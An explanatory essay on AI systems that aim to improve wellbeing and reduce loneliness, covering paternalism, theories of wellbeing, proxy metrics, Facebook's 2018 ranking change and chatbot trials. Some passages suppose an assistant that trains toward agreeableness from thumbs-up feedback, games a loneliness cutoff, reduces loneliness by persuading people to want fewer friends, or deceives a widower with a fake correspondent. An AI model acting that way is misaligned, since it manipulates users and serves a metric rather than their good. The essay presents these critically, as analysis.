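# AI intervention at scale to improve wellbeing and social integration, and the problem of paternalism

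## What is an AI intervention for people's own good?

AI systems sort people's news, suggest contacts and answer questions about health, money and love. Some developers and public bodies also want these systems to make people happier, less lonely or better connected. An intervention here is a deliberate change that an AI system makes to people's information, contacts, advice or resources in order to alter how their lives go. Such a change can help people, but it can also be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good.

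Suppose a city gives its million residents an AI assistant and instructs it to reduce loneliness. It could do this in four ways. It could give advice, say to a widower who mentions that he has eaten alone all week. It could reorder residents' news and social media feeds so that a neighbour's invitation to a street party appears above celebrity gossip. It could suggest contacts, such as by introducing two people who both want a chess partner. If the city gave it the authority, it could also allocate places or money, such as seats in a cookery class or taxi vouchers for people who cannot easily reach their friends.

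People already run such schemes without AI. The OECD's *Social Connections and Loneliness in OECD Countries* describes Seoul's plan for "Mind Convenience Stores", open spaces where residents can share a meal, and a Lithuanian programme in which doctors refer older people to free group activities nearby. An AI assistant could make these referrals instead of doctors, for a whole city at once. *AI Agents for Facilitating Social Interactions and Wellbeing* (Hamada and Kanai, 2022) sorts "wellbeing AI" by whether it deals with individuals or groups, and by whether it analyses or intervenes. Software that detects signs of depression in someone's posts only analyses; the intervention begins when a person or the assistant acts on the finding. An intervention on a group may change the social ties themselves by strengthening, removing or moving them.

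### How this differs from other software

Nearly all software shapes behaviour, including a shop's website that lists its most profitable kettle first. Systems differ in their target, the outcome that people build or instruct them to improve. Ordinary product design aims to increase sales or engagement (users' time and attention). In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) distinguish paternalism from exploitation by whose good the influence serves. A paternalist steers someone towards what the paternalist thinks is best for that person, while an exploiter steers them for his own or a third party's material gain. They raise concerns about exploitation by social media platforms that profit from engagement even when it harms users' health. The same reordering of a feed could be paternalistic or exploitative, depending on whose good it is meant to serve.

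The city can also easily drift back into running an engagement product. Nobody can observe loneliness directly, so officials need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as answers to a monthly survey. If they settle for minutes spent talking to the assistant, the target becomes engagement again.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, asks when a system might acceptably "constrain, redirect or resist a user's stated or short-term preferences" for the sake of longer-term flourishing. The question hardly arises for AI that only carries out requests, like a translation program, but it does for the city's assistant. When a resident wants a film to watch alone for the fifth evening running, the assistant can either name a film or bring up the chess club.

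### Wellbeing, integration, loneliness, autonomy

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and their proposals include pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, and a list of goods such as friendship. Surveys usually measure subjective wellbeing, which Hamada and Kanai divide into how people feel from day to day and how they judge their lives against their own ideals.

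Social integration is the extent to which people have ties, take part and find acceptance in the groups and society around them. Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the relationships they have and those they want. Someone with a busy social life may therefore be very lonely, while a contented hermit is not lonely despite having little social integration. Because loneliness depends partly on what people want, the city's assistant could reduce it without adding any friendships, by persuading people to want fewer.

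Autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to run their own life by their own judgment. Liberty is narrower, roughly the absence of obstacles that others put in the way of action. Locking someone in a room takes away their liberty. Lying to them may undermine their autonomy without restricting their liberty, because it can distort their judgment while leaving all their options open.

### Dworkin's three conditions

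The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out an influential analysis of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by leaving it undone, when:

1. the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it;
3. the actor does it only because he or she believes that it will improve that person's welfare, or otherwise serve that person's interests, values or good.

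Dworkin's earlier 1972 definition, quoted in *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), covered only "liberty of action" and referred to a person "being coerced". The wider wording suits AI better because chatbots seldom coerce anyone.

Software may not be able to believe anything. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, concedes that an app has no intentions and no concept of what is good for its user. He relies instead on goal-directed behaviour. The app behaves as if it had such a concept because its programmers gave it a measurable goal. With this change, the conditions apply to the city's assistant, and four cases show how much each condition matters.

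The assistant reorders residents' feeds, moving local invitations up and quarrels down. It removes nothing and tells nobody. This is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers choice without forbidding any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. The city means it for the residents' good. They have not consented, since they do not know about it, and Dworkin's definition of paternalism does not require that they object. Kühler doubts that general consent to an app covers each particular influence, so accepting the terms of use may not count as consent to the reordering. Similarly, someone who lets a friend influence her everyday decisions can still complain if the friend hides good options from her.

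Interference is the difficult condition to establish when a feed is reordered, because every post remains available and a feed has to have some order. *Internal and External Paternalism* proposes a broader condition that requires only interference with a person's decision-making, which a covert reordering plausibly meets. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry considers a narrower condition for nudges, under which an influence limits a person's autonomy if, on learning of it, she would reject it and it would stop working on her. By that test, the same feed could be paternalistic towards one resident but not towards her neighbour.

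Suppose a resident is about to cancel a visit, and the assistant points out, unasked, that he has cancelled the last three. He can ignore the warning and still has all his options. Dworkin holds that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy, and this warning seems similar. It is benevolent and may annoy him, but it is not paternalistic. A false warning would be different, because Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference.

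True warnings can also influence people's choices. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2013) distinguishes informing choices from influencing them, but points out that the selection and framing of information blur the difference. A government that gave cars letter grades for fuel economy would direct buyers' attention to one feature among many. An AI assistant that always mentioned the risks of solitude and never its pleasures would do something similar.

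An assistant assigns a retired man who lives alone to a Tuesday lunch club, and the city makes his housing subsidy depend on attendance. The requirement clearly interferes with him, and he has not agreed to it. If the city imposes it only for his sake, this is paternalism on any definition. The verdict changes if he applied for the scheme knowing its rules, because he then consented to them. It also changes if the assistant refuses him a seat because somebody else needs it more, since it then acts for the other person's good.

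The city might instead offer him lunches when he would rather have the cash. This resembles a puzzle of Dworkin's, in which a father who doesn't trust one child with money leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty the child has lost. A real city would probably also have other motives, such as reducing health spending. Dworkin himself asks whether "only" is too strict.

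**Help the person asked for.** A woman asks an AI assistant to find a choir that takes beginners. It finds three, she picks one, and it drafts an email for her. She consented and nothing interferes with her judgment, so this is not paternalism, however much the choir improves her life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies conversations with language models by their potential to lead users into actions that do not express their own values. It puts this kind of help at its lowest level, "none", where the AI helps the user clarify goals and explore options, and the user keeps control of the choice.

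People can also ask to be restrained. London and Heidari describe software that someone installs before a night of drinking to stop himself from sending messages he would regret. They count it as justified paternalism, but his earlier consent arguably means that it is not paternalism under Dworkin's conditions. The consent has to come from the person subject to the intervention. In another of London and Heidari's cases, somebody buys a monitoring system for an older adult who values privacy above safety, and the buyer's consent does not substitute for hers.

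### Soft and hard, means and ends

Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines it as the doctrine that paternalism can be justifiable only when the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody present speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go on if he does. Hard paternalism also permits overriding informed, voluntary choices. A hard paternalist would, at least sometimes, keep him off the bridge even if he knows the danger and wants to cross.

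Sunstein uses "soft" and "hard" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. For him, they describe how large a burden an intervention places on the chooser, on a continuum from a mild advertisement to prison. Gripping a man by the arm at the bridge is soft in the sense that the philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced, because the only purpose is to check what he knows, but it would be well towards the hard end of Sunstein's scale because it uses force. Dworkin and Arneson use Feinberg's sense, which is the relevant one for asking whether an AI system may override people who know what they are doing.

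Means paternalism corrects how people pursue their own goals, while ends paternalism replaces the goals. Dworkin calls them weak and strong paternalism. In Kühler's examples, you plan to take the bus to a concert, and a friend who thinks the bus is too slow orders you a taxi. This is means paternalism, because she accepts that you want to hear the concert. If she keeps you at home because she considers concerts a waste of your time, it is ends paternalism.

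A resident who longs for company but keeps cancelling visits has trouble with the means to their own goal. The hermit doesn't want company, so an assistant that pushed him towards the lunch club would be replacing his goal with the city's. The distinction between means and ends depends on how broadly the end is described. Sunstein notes that almost any paternalism can pass as help with means if the end is "for life to go well", and almost none can if the end is to smoke this cigarette right now. Kühler thought that a health app with one programmed goal could not tell whether its user valued health as a means or as an end, but a conversational assistant can at least ask the user.

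### How to read the experiments

The city could use a randomized trial to test whether its assistant works. Researchers would decide by lot who receives the assistant (the treatment group) and who receives nothing or something else (the control group). In large groups, chance spreads all other differences roughly evenly, including those nobody thought to measure, so a later gap between the groups is good evidence of an effect. Comparing residents who use the assistant with residents who do not is less reliable, because the users may have been lonelier or more outgoing to begin with. Surveying users before and after is also less reliable, because people tend to seek help at a low point and many would have felt better within a month anyway.

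The choice of control group matters a great deal, because an assistant may work better than nothing and still do no better than a weekly phone call from a volunteer. Both groups should also answer the same questionnaires, because answering can change people. Sunstein cites a study of bank customers who became less likely to incur overdraft fees in the month after taking surveys about them. In trials that alter people's contacts, the effects can spread to the control group. If a treated resident starts to ring an untreated friend, the friend gets less lonely too, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks. Researchers can limit this by randomizing whole neighbourhoods, but they then have fewer units to compare.

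Researchers preregister a study by publishing what they will measure, and how they will analyse it, before they see the data. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A team that tests an assistant that has no effect on twenty independent outcomes therefore has a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and could report only that one. If the team preregistered the study, readers can see from the plan that it intended to measure the other nineteen outcomes too.

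Trials use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of a measure in a population:

effect in SD = (treatment average − control average) ÷ SD

On a loneliness questionnaire with scores from 20 to 80 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10, a control group average of 42 and a treatment group average of 40 would give an effect of −0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person is less lonely than about 58% of the control group. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.28 SD to either side of the estimate, which is too wide to distinguish an effect of 0.2 SD from zero. A trial needs about 6,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05 SD.

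An effect of 0.05 SD is half a point on that questionnaire, which hardly anyone would notice. But suppose the city counts everyone who scores more than 1.5 SD above the average as severely lonely. If scores follow a bell curve, that is about 66,800 of its million residents. If every score fell by 0.05 SD, about 6,200 fewer people would be above that cutoff. An equal rise would add about 6,700. Both figures assume that the trial's result applies to the whole city, which it may not if the participants were volunteers.

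They also assume that everyone changes by the same amount. An average improvement of 0.05 SD could instead mean that one resident in twenty improves by a full SD and the rest don't change, or that many people gain a little while a few get much worse. The average alone doesn't show which of these happened, and the people who got worse may never have asked for the assistant's help.

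## What should count as making people better off?

A trial can show that the city's assistant lowered loneliness scores, but whether it made anyone's life better depends on what a good life consists of. The assistant's builders have to take at least a rough position on this, because they must give the software something measurable to optimize, and the right measure depends on which theory of a good life they accept.

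### Theories of wellbeing

Hedonists hold that a life goes well insofar as it contains pleasure and lacks pain. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham proposed to weigh each pleasure by its intensity, duration and a few other features, then add up the pleasures and subtract the pains. An AI with this target would need to know only how people feel from moment to moment throughout their lives.

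That last point bothers most critics. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. While plugged in, you would believe that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not merely to have the experience of doing them. If so, we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. A chatbot that convinced the city's widower that he was writing to an old schoolfriend might please him as much as the friend would. In that case, a hedonist has to say that he is equally well off, at least until he finds out.

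Hedonists can reply that people refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by telling participants that they were already in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When he gave no details of the life outside, close to half chose to stay. This attachment therefore probably explains some of the refusals, but not why the other participants wanted to leave a life they knew for one they knew nothing about.

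Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, however it feels. An AI would have to find out what people want and whether they get it. Software already does this crudely when it treats a click as a sign of what someone wanted. But people often want things because of mistaken beliefs, so many desire theorists count only what someone would want if well informed. The AI would then have to estimate choices that people haven't made.

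Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a hard case for the theory that wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires. Parfit offers to make you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for an injection, and he will supply the drug for the rest of your life. The theory implies that you should agree, since you would gain and satisfy a strong desire every day, but hardly anyone would accept the offer. A news feed that created an urge to check it and then satisfied the urge would also count as a benefit. Parfit suggests counting only "global" desires, which concern how one's life goes as a whole. The AI would then have to ask people about their lives, because their clicks reveal mostly local desires.

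On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples include knowledge and the awareness of true beauty, and John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), also lists play and friendship. To apply such a theory, an AI would need an indicator for each item and a rule for trading one against another. Statistical offices have built similar measures, though they don't present them as philosophical theories. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reproduces the OECD's Better Life Index, which covers eleven domains with indicators ranging from rooms per person to voter turnout.

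Peter Railton raised the standard complaint against list theories in *Facts and Values* (1986): a view of someone's good is alienated if it allows that good to have no appeal at all to that person. If friendship is on the list, for example, a contented hermit lacks an important good, even though he fully understands what he is missing and doesn't want it. A list theorist can answer that solitude brings him other goods on the list, but then has to say how much friendship those goods can make up for, and for which people.

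In his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), Amartya Sen argued that we should look instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and to be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has the option to eat. Martha Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) lists ten central capabilities, including affiliation, play and control over one's environment. An assistant with this target would check whether the retired man could get to the lunch club by bus, afford it and be welcome there, and would leave the decision to go to him. On this view, the hermit is not deprived as long as there is an open invitation to join others.

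But a person can have good options and still have a bad life. Imagine two women with the same income, the same health and the same number of friends who would gladly see them. One of them sits at home every evening, miserable. A capability theorist may say that something, perhaps depression, must be blocking her. That could be true, but the theorist is then inferring her options from how her life has turned out, and the capability approach was supposed to measure the two separately. Nussbaum also offers her list of capabilities as a minimum that governments owe their citizens, which is less than a full account of how well a life goes.

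Perhaps the city doesn't need to settle any of this. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI researchers, surveys the theories, finds no consensus, and recommends building on factors that most people accept, such as supportive relationships and meaningful work. For most purposes this seems right. If the widower makes a good friend, he is better off by all of these theories. But the essay also says that human benefit must be grounded in "the lived experience of humans", which is the claim that Nozick's machine calls into question. The theories conflict over AI companions, because the conversation may be pleasant and wanted while the friendship is missing.

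### The measures in use

To measure momentary mood, researchers ask people at random times of day how they feel, or have them reconstruct the previous day episode by episode. This comes closest to what Bentham wanted, but it leaves out how people judge their lives, which can differ greatly from how they feel. *What are the most promising policies to increase wellbeing?*, Beuchot's scoping review for the Happier Lives Institute, finds that unemployment lowers life satisfaction for years, in some studies even after people are back in work. The evidence on mood is thinner and mixed. One study in the review found that unemployed people felt no worse over the day than employed people; they enjoyed each activity less but spent more of their time on enjoyable ones. In German data, mood recovered within one or two years but life satisfaction did not. A city that surveyed life satisfaction might therefore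 judge an AI that found people jobs very successful, while measures of mood might show almost no benefit.

Surveys usually measure life satisfaction by asking "overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. Stray notes that answers correlate with how people make major life decisions and that the question is similarly reliable across cultures. But a single number gives little information about what is wrong, and equally satisfied people may choose different numbers. The average also goes up if the unhappiest residents die or move away, because they can no longer answer.

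One wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. An assistant that raised a thousand people's answers by half a point for two years would produce 1,000 WELLBYs. The British Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, which lets officials compare a befriending scheme with a road bypass. The method assumes that a step from 2 to 3 is equal to a step from 7 to 8, which nobody has shown. It also has all the faults of the life satisfaction question it relies on.

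Loneliness has its own measures, such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In the current version, people answer twenty questions on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (always), for a total between 20 and 80. A short version has three questions, which ask how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. None of these questions distinguishes a friend's company from a chatbot's. A lower score also can't show whether people have more company or have only come to want less.

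Measures of social ties are more external. Researchers ask people to name those with whom they discuss important matters, count how often they meet friends, or ask whether they have anyone to rely on in trouble. Such counts can identify an isolated person who never complains, but they don't measure the quality of a tie, so a brother who bullies you counts as much as one who doesn't. Surveys of trust commonly ask whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. Respondents have to decide who "most people" are, so someone who has only met people like himself may give a very trusting answer.

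### Better connected and worse off

More ties and more trust are good for most people, but that doesn't make them part of everyone's wellbeing. Suppose the assistant finds a lonely newcomer a place in a lunch club whose other members all share a religion. They are kind to him as long as he doesn't mention that he has none. He now has a dozen ties and somebody to rely on in trouble, but he spends every Tuesday lunch pretending to be religious. Similarly, Stray warns that falling polarization scores may only mean that minority voices "have been effectively silenced."

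Contact can also be unwelcome. A woman who has left a violent husband will still share many friends with him, so software that looks for missing links in a social network would rate them an excellent match. If they resumed contact, any measure that counts social ties would record it as a success.

Or suppose that the city closes a club for deaf residents and finds its members places in ordinary clubs near their homes. Deaf and hearing people now meet more often, so integration rises on most measures, but the members have lost the one place where conversation was easy. If they are 1% of the population and lose a full point of life satisfaction while everyone else gains 0.05, the city's average still rises by about 0.04 points. The city would notice their loss only if it looked at deaf residents separately, which it would do only if it had already thought of them as a group that might lose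 out.

### Two policies for one city

Even with an agreed measure, a city has to decide how to combine its residents' scores. In an invented example, a city of 1,000,000 people measures life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Its 50,000 lonely residents all score 3 and the other 950,000 all score 7. The city can afford only one of two policies, and the effects of either would last a year.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
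|---|---|---|
| Who gains | all 1,000,000 residents | the 50,000 lonely residents |
| Gain per person | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Total gain in points | 300,000 | 75,000 |
| Lonely residents' score afterwards | 3.3 | 4.5 |

A planner who adds up the points chooses A, which produces four times as many. In WELLBYs at the Treasury's price, A is worth £3.9 billion and B £975 million. But if B's effects lasted more than four years while A's still faded after one, B would have the higher total. So the choice depends on how long the effects last, and few trials run long enough to include a follow-up survey that would measure this.

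Someone who gives priority to the worst off counts a point as more valuable when it goes to a person with a low score. Say that each point for a lonely resident counts *w* times as much as a point for anyone else:

value of A = (950,000 × 0.3) + (50,000 × 0.3 × *w*) = 285,000 + 15,000*w*

value of B = 50,000 × 1.5 × *w* = 75,000*w*

B beats A when *w* is above 4.75. A planner who counts lonely people's points double chooses A, and one who counts them five times chooses B. A planner who cares only about the worst-off residents chooses B without needing a weight.

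Suppose the city's target is the number of lonely people, and it counts anyone who scores below 4 as lonely. Policy A leaves all 50,000 of them lonely, whereas B brings the number to zero. But these results depend on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 5, neither policy would change the count. If the lonely residents had started at 3.8, A would have moved them all above the original cutoff by raising each score only 0.3. A system that optimized the count would learn to target people just below the cutoff and ignore those at 1, who are harder to move across it.

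B's effect would also be hard to detect in citywide data, because it raises the city's average by only 0.075 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 2, as is typical for this question, that is less than 0.04 standard deviations. A trial comparing random samples of all residents would then need about 11,200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

### How a proxy and its target come apart

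In ordinary use the assistant has access only to messages, clicks and replies, so its builders have to choose a proxy for wellbeing from among these. The proxy may be good when they choose it and then get worse because the system optimizes it.

Suppose that a post has some value T for its reader's relationships, and that a platform ranks posts by a proxy P, the number of comments it expects them to attract. Comments depend partly on T and partly on everything else that makes people type, such as outrage. Call that E, so that P = T + E. If T and E are independent and follow bell curves around zero, then among posts with a given proxy score

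average T = P × variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of E).

If E has four times the variance of T, a post that scores 10 on the proxy is worth only 2 on average. The absolute gap between score and value grows as the platform selects harder for comments. In a worse case, outrage attracts comments and also damages relationships so badly that the posts with the highest proxy scores are worse for readers than the average post.

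People then adapt to the metric. Once publishers learn that comments bring readers, they write to attract comments, and the number of comments no longer measures what it did when the engineers chose it. Stray cites Goodhart's law as the general rule and recommends that companies keep monitoring and changing their metrics.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language models should offer an opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing. They describe the main technical obstacle as credit assignment, or working out which replies contributed to the outcome. Suppose a resident exchanges 200 messages with the assistant over six months and then reports feeling less lonely. That single report covers all 200 messages, and it also reflects her new job and the arrival of spring. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and applies to one reply. Because thumbs-ups are more plentiful,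 training relies on them, and the assistant gets better at being agreeable.

Social media companies have also chosen measures because they supply more data. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who trained on completed views rather than survey responses because completed views were orders of magnitude more plentiful. Companies test changes on random groups of users, but usually for much less than six months, and longer tests can reverse the result. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Tests of any length miss some harms because they affect the control group too, as when a ranking rule damages a country's politics.

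### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Stray nevertheless thinks that companies should include community wellbeing in what they optimize for. He asks a company to identify the community that its system affects and involve the members, choose a measure, use it to judge managers or steer the algorithm, and then check the outcomes and revise. Judging managers partly avoids the timing problem. A yearly survey is too slow to train a ranking model, but a product team can learn from it that the year went badly and respond in ways that no algorithm would find, such as abandoning personalized ranking. Stray doubts that better user controls would be enough, because most people keep the default settings and choices that suit each person can together make everyone worse off. He admits that a company would struggle to show how much of any change in life satisfaction it had caused. *A framework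 for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* describes a later, smaller attempt, in which a university built wellbeing feedback with its own community during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Stray's main example of a platform that had already tried something similar was Facebook. In December 2017, two Facebook researchers summarized studies suggesting that passive scrolling makes people feel worse and that interacting with people they care about can be good for them. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams would shift their goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". Working from public statements, Stray concluded that Facebook surveyed a panel of thousands of users about what they had found meaningful and trained a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions. The company told investors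 that changes to its video recommendations had cut time on Facebook by roughly 5%, or 50 million hours a day. Stray took this as evidence that a large company would accept less engagement for a social purpose. He also noted that Facebook had not reported consulting users or published any evaluation of the effects on their wellbeing.

A year later, leaked company documents gave a different picture of the measure. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes an internal points system. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers that depended on how close the two people were. Before multipliers, a quarrel of ten significant comments therefore earned as many points as 300 likes. The points rewarded activity, although the survey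 had asked users what was meaningful to them.

The documents also revealed a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and Facebook feared that people would eventually leave. The change worked by that standard. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also got some real benefits. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said that their feeds had got worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties and publishers have reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, so this is weak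 evidence about the size of the effect, but it fits what the company's researchers were finding about reshares. A Facebook spokesman, asked about the findings, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that these had been growing for decades.

Outside researchers have since tried to measure the effect. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) collected the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed and compared a sample of their posts with a statistical forecast of what would have happened without the change. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth. A 15.5% rise would take a share of 18%, the study's average for the decade, to about 21%. The number of political posts hardly changed, so non-political posts must have become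 scarcer. The data cover what pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed users, and elections and the pandemic may also have affected the share in those years. The paper itself treats the figures as better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Claims of a partisan effect are shakier. Miami University's *new research shows facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022) reports that users shared local Democratic parties' posts almost 50% more than local Republican parties' posts in the first half of 2018, but only half as much as the Republican posts a year later. However, the shift came in the autumn, months after Facebook announced the algorithm change. Salon's *Facebook algorithm may favor GOP over Democrats* (2022) reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, told reporters the data "doesn't add up" with what the change did.

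Facebook was able to fix some of the formula's faults with little loss of user activity. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that company data scientists had confirmed by 2019 that posts with many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Executives turned down several proposals to reduce the reaction's weight. When Facebook set it to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Zuckerberg was more reluctant about reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for the reshares and comments they would attract further down the chain, but Hagey and Horwitz report that he would not extend the change if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", the same proxy that was causing the harm.

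Narayanan suspects that another fix backfired. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept the weight of a comment high, which probably favoured posts that provoke arguments. The following year it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking (2024)*.

None of this establishes how the 2018 change affected loneliness. Meta was capable of studying that. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) describes a court filing by school districts that are suing the company. According to the filing, a 2020 Meta study found that people who left Facebook for a week reported less loneliness and depression. Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed. The study also tested the effect of leaving Facebook, not of changing the ranking formula.

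Later researchers have at least asked users more directly. The survey in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) includes a question about whether people have "experienced a meaningful connection with others on Facebook" in the last two weeks. A quarrel of ten long comments wouldn't count on this measure unless someone in it felt a connection. A platform could still learn to produce a feeling of connection without any friendship, and a yes-or-no answer every two weeks provides very little information for learning anything else.

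## Does talking to an AI make people happier or less lonely?

A chatbot is easier to test than a ranking formula because one person's conversations with it have little direct effect on other people, so researchers can compare participants who are given it with those who aren't. Several teams have run such trials. Most found that people felt better straight after a conversation, but the teams that followed people for weeks found little lasting improvement.

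### Mood now and wellbeing later

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues asked people to rate their loneliness before and after daily sessions with a chatbot in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). The ratings fell by about 7.6 points from an average of 36.6, or roughly a fifth, and the drop was significant on every day of the study. On most days the ratings were also lower than in a control group. But people who have just had a friendly conversation may partly be rating their mood rather than their loneliness, and a short chat with software probably does little to give them the relationships they want.

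*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made the chatbot warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activations. The warmest versions produced jokes, expressions of feeling and claims of lived experience, while the coldest gave formal, impersonal replies. People felt slightly more positive (by about 2.5 percentage points) after talking to a warm version than a cold one, but this difference shrank over the month.

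By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to people's health scores. A combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing differed by 0.00 SD between users of the warm and cold versions, and a score for loneliness and social connectedness differed by 0.04 SD. The confidence intervals exclude effects larger than about 0.1 SD in either direction.

Warm and cold chatbots might still have helped people equally. To check, Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once. A month later, people who had discussed emotional matters every weekday had no better emotional health than those who had talked once, while people who had discussed government policy every weekday did slightly better than the one-time group. Both comparisons are fairly weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. They did randomize the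 topic within the main trial, where people who talked about their feelings ended up 0.06 SD worse off than those who talked about policy. Kirk and colleagues think it is more likely that the emotional conversations failed to help than that they caused harm.

Some participants became attached to the chatbot anyway. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Nearly a quarter of participants grew sadder at these endings while liking the chatbot less. This pattern resembles dependence, although it is far from a clinical diagnosis.

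In the first session of the same trial, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. A developer who trained a model on ratings of a single first conversation would overestimate how much warmth people want from something they use every day.

### Advice that people follow

The institute also tested whether advice helps people more than casual conversation does. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents, let each choose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a single 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight groups received advice, one for each combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety,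 whether it was told to suggest concrete actions, and whether it had the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said that they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because GPT-4o makes suggestions whatever the topic. The difference is about 16 percentage points. People were not much more cautious when the matter was serious. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. These are self-reports, and some participants may not have wanted to admit that they had done nothing.

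Wellbeing, however, was no higher in the advice groups than in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues measured it by combining ten questionnaires into one score. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower, perhaps because talking about your problems for 20 minutes is less pleasant than talking about your hobbies. At follow-up the difference was 0.02, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of people whose depression or anxiety had clearly worsened was similar in all nine groups, at about 6–8%.

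People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true of suggestions about hobbies. Acting on any plan may help people, or those who were about to improve anyway may have been more likely to act.

All nine groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how any of them would have fared without one. Advice and chats about hobbies might do equal lasting good, which would leave no difference between them. This seems unlikely, because wellbeing had returned to roughly its starting level in both conditions by the follow-up. The institute also screened every reply and replaced any that its classifier flagged as harmful. Without this filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message, so the safety findings may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

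The evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot helps people more when it knows more about them. When GPT-4o had participants' personal details, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. These participants' wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher than in the other advice groups, but no higher than in the hobby group. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with access to earlier conversations, and this made no difference to either health score.

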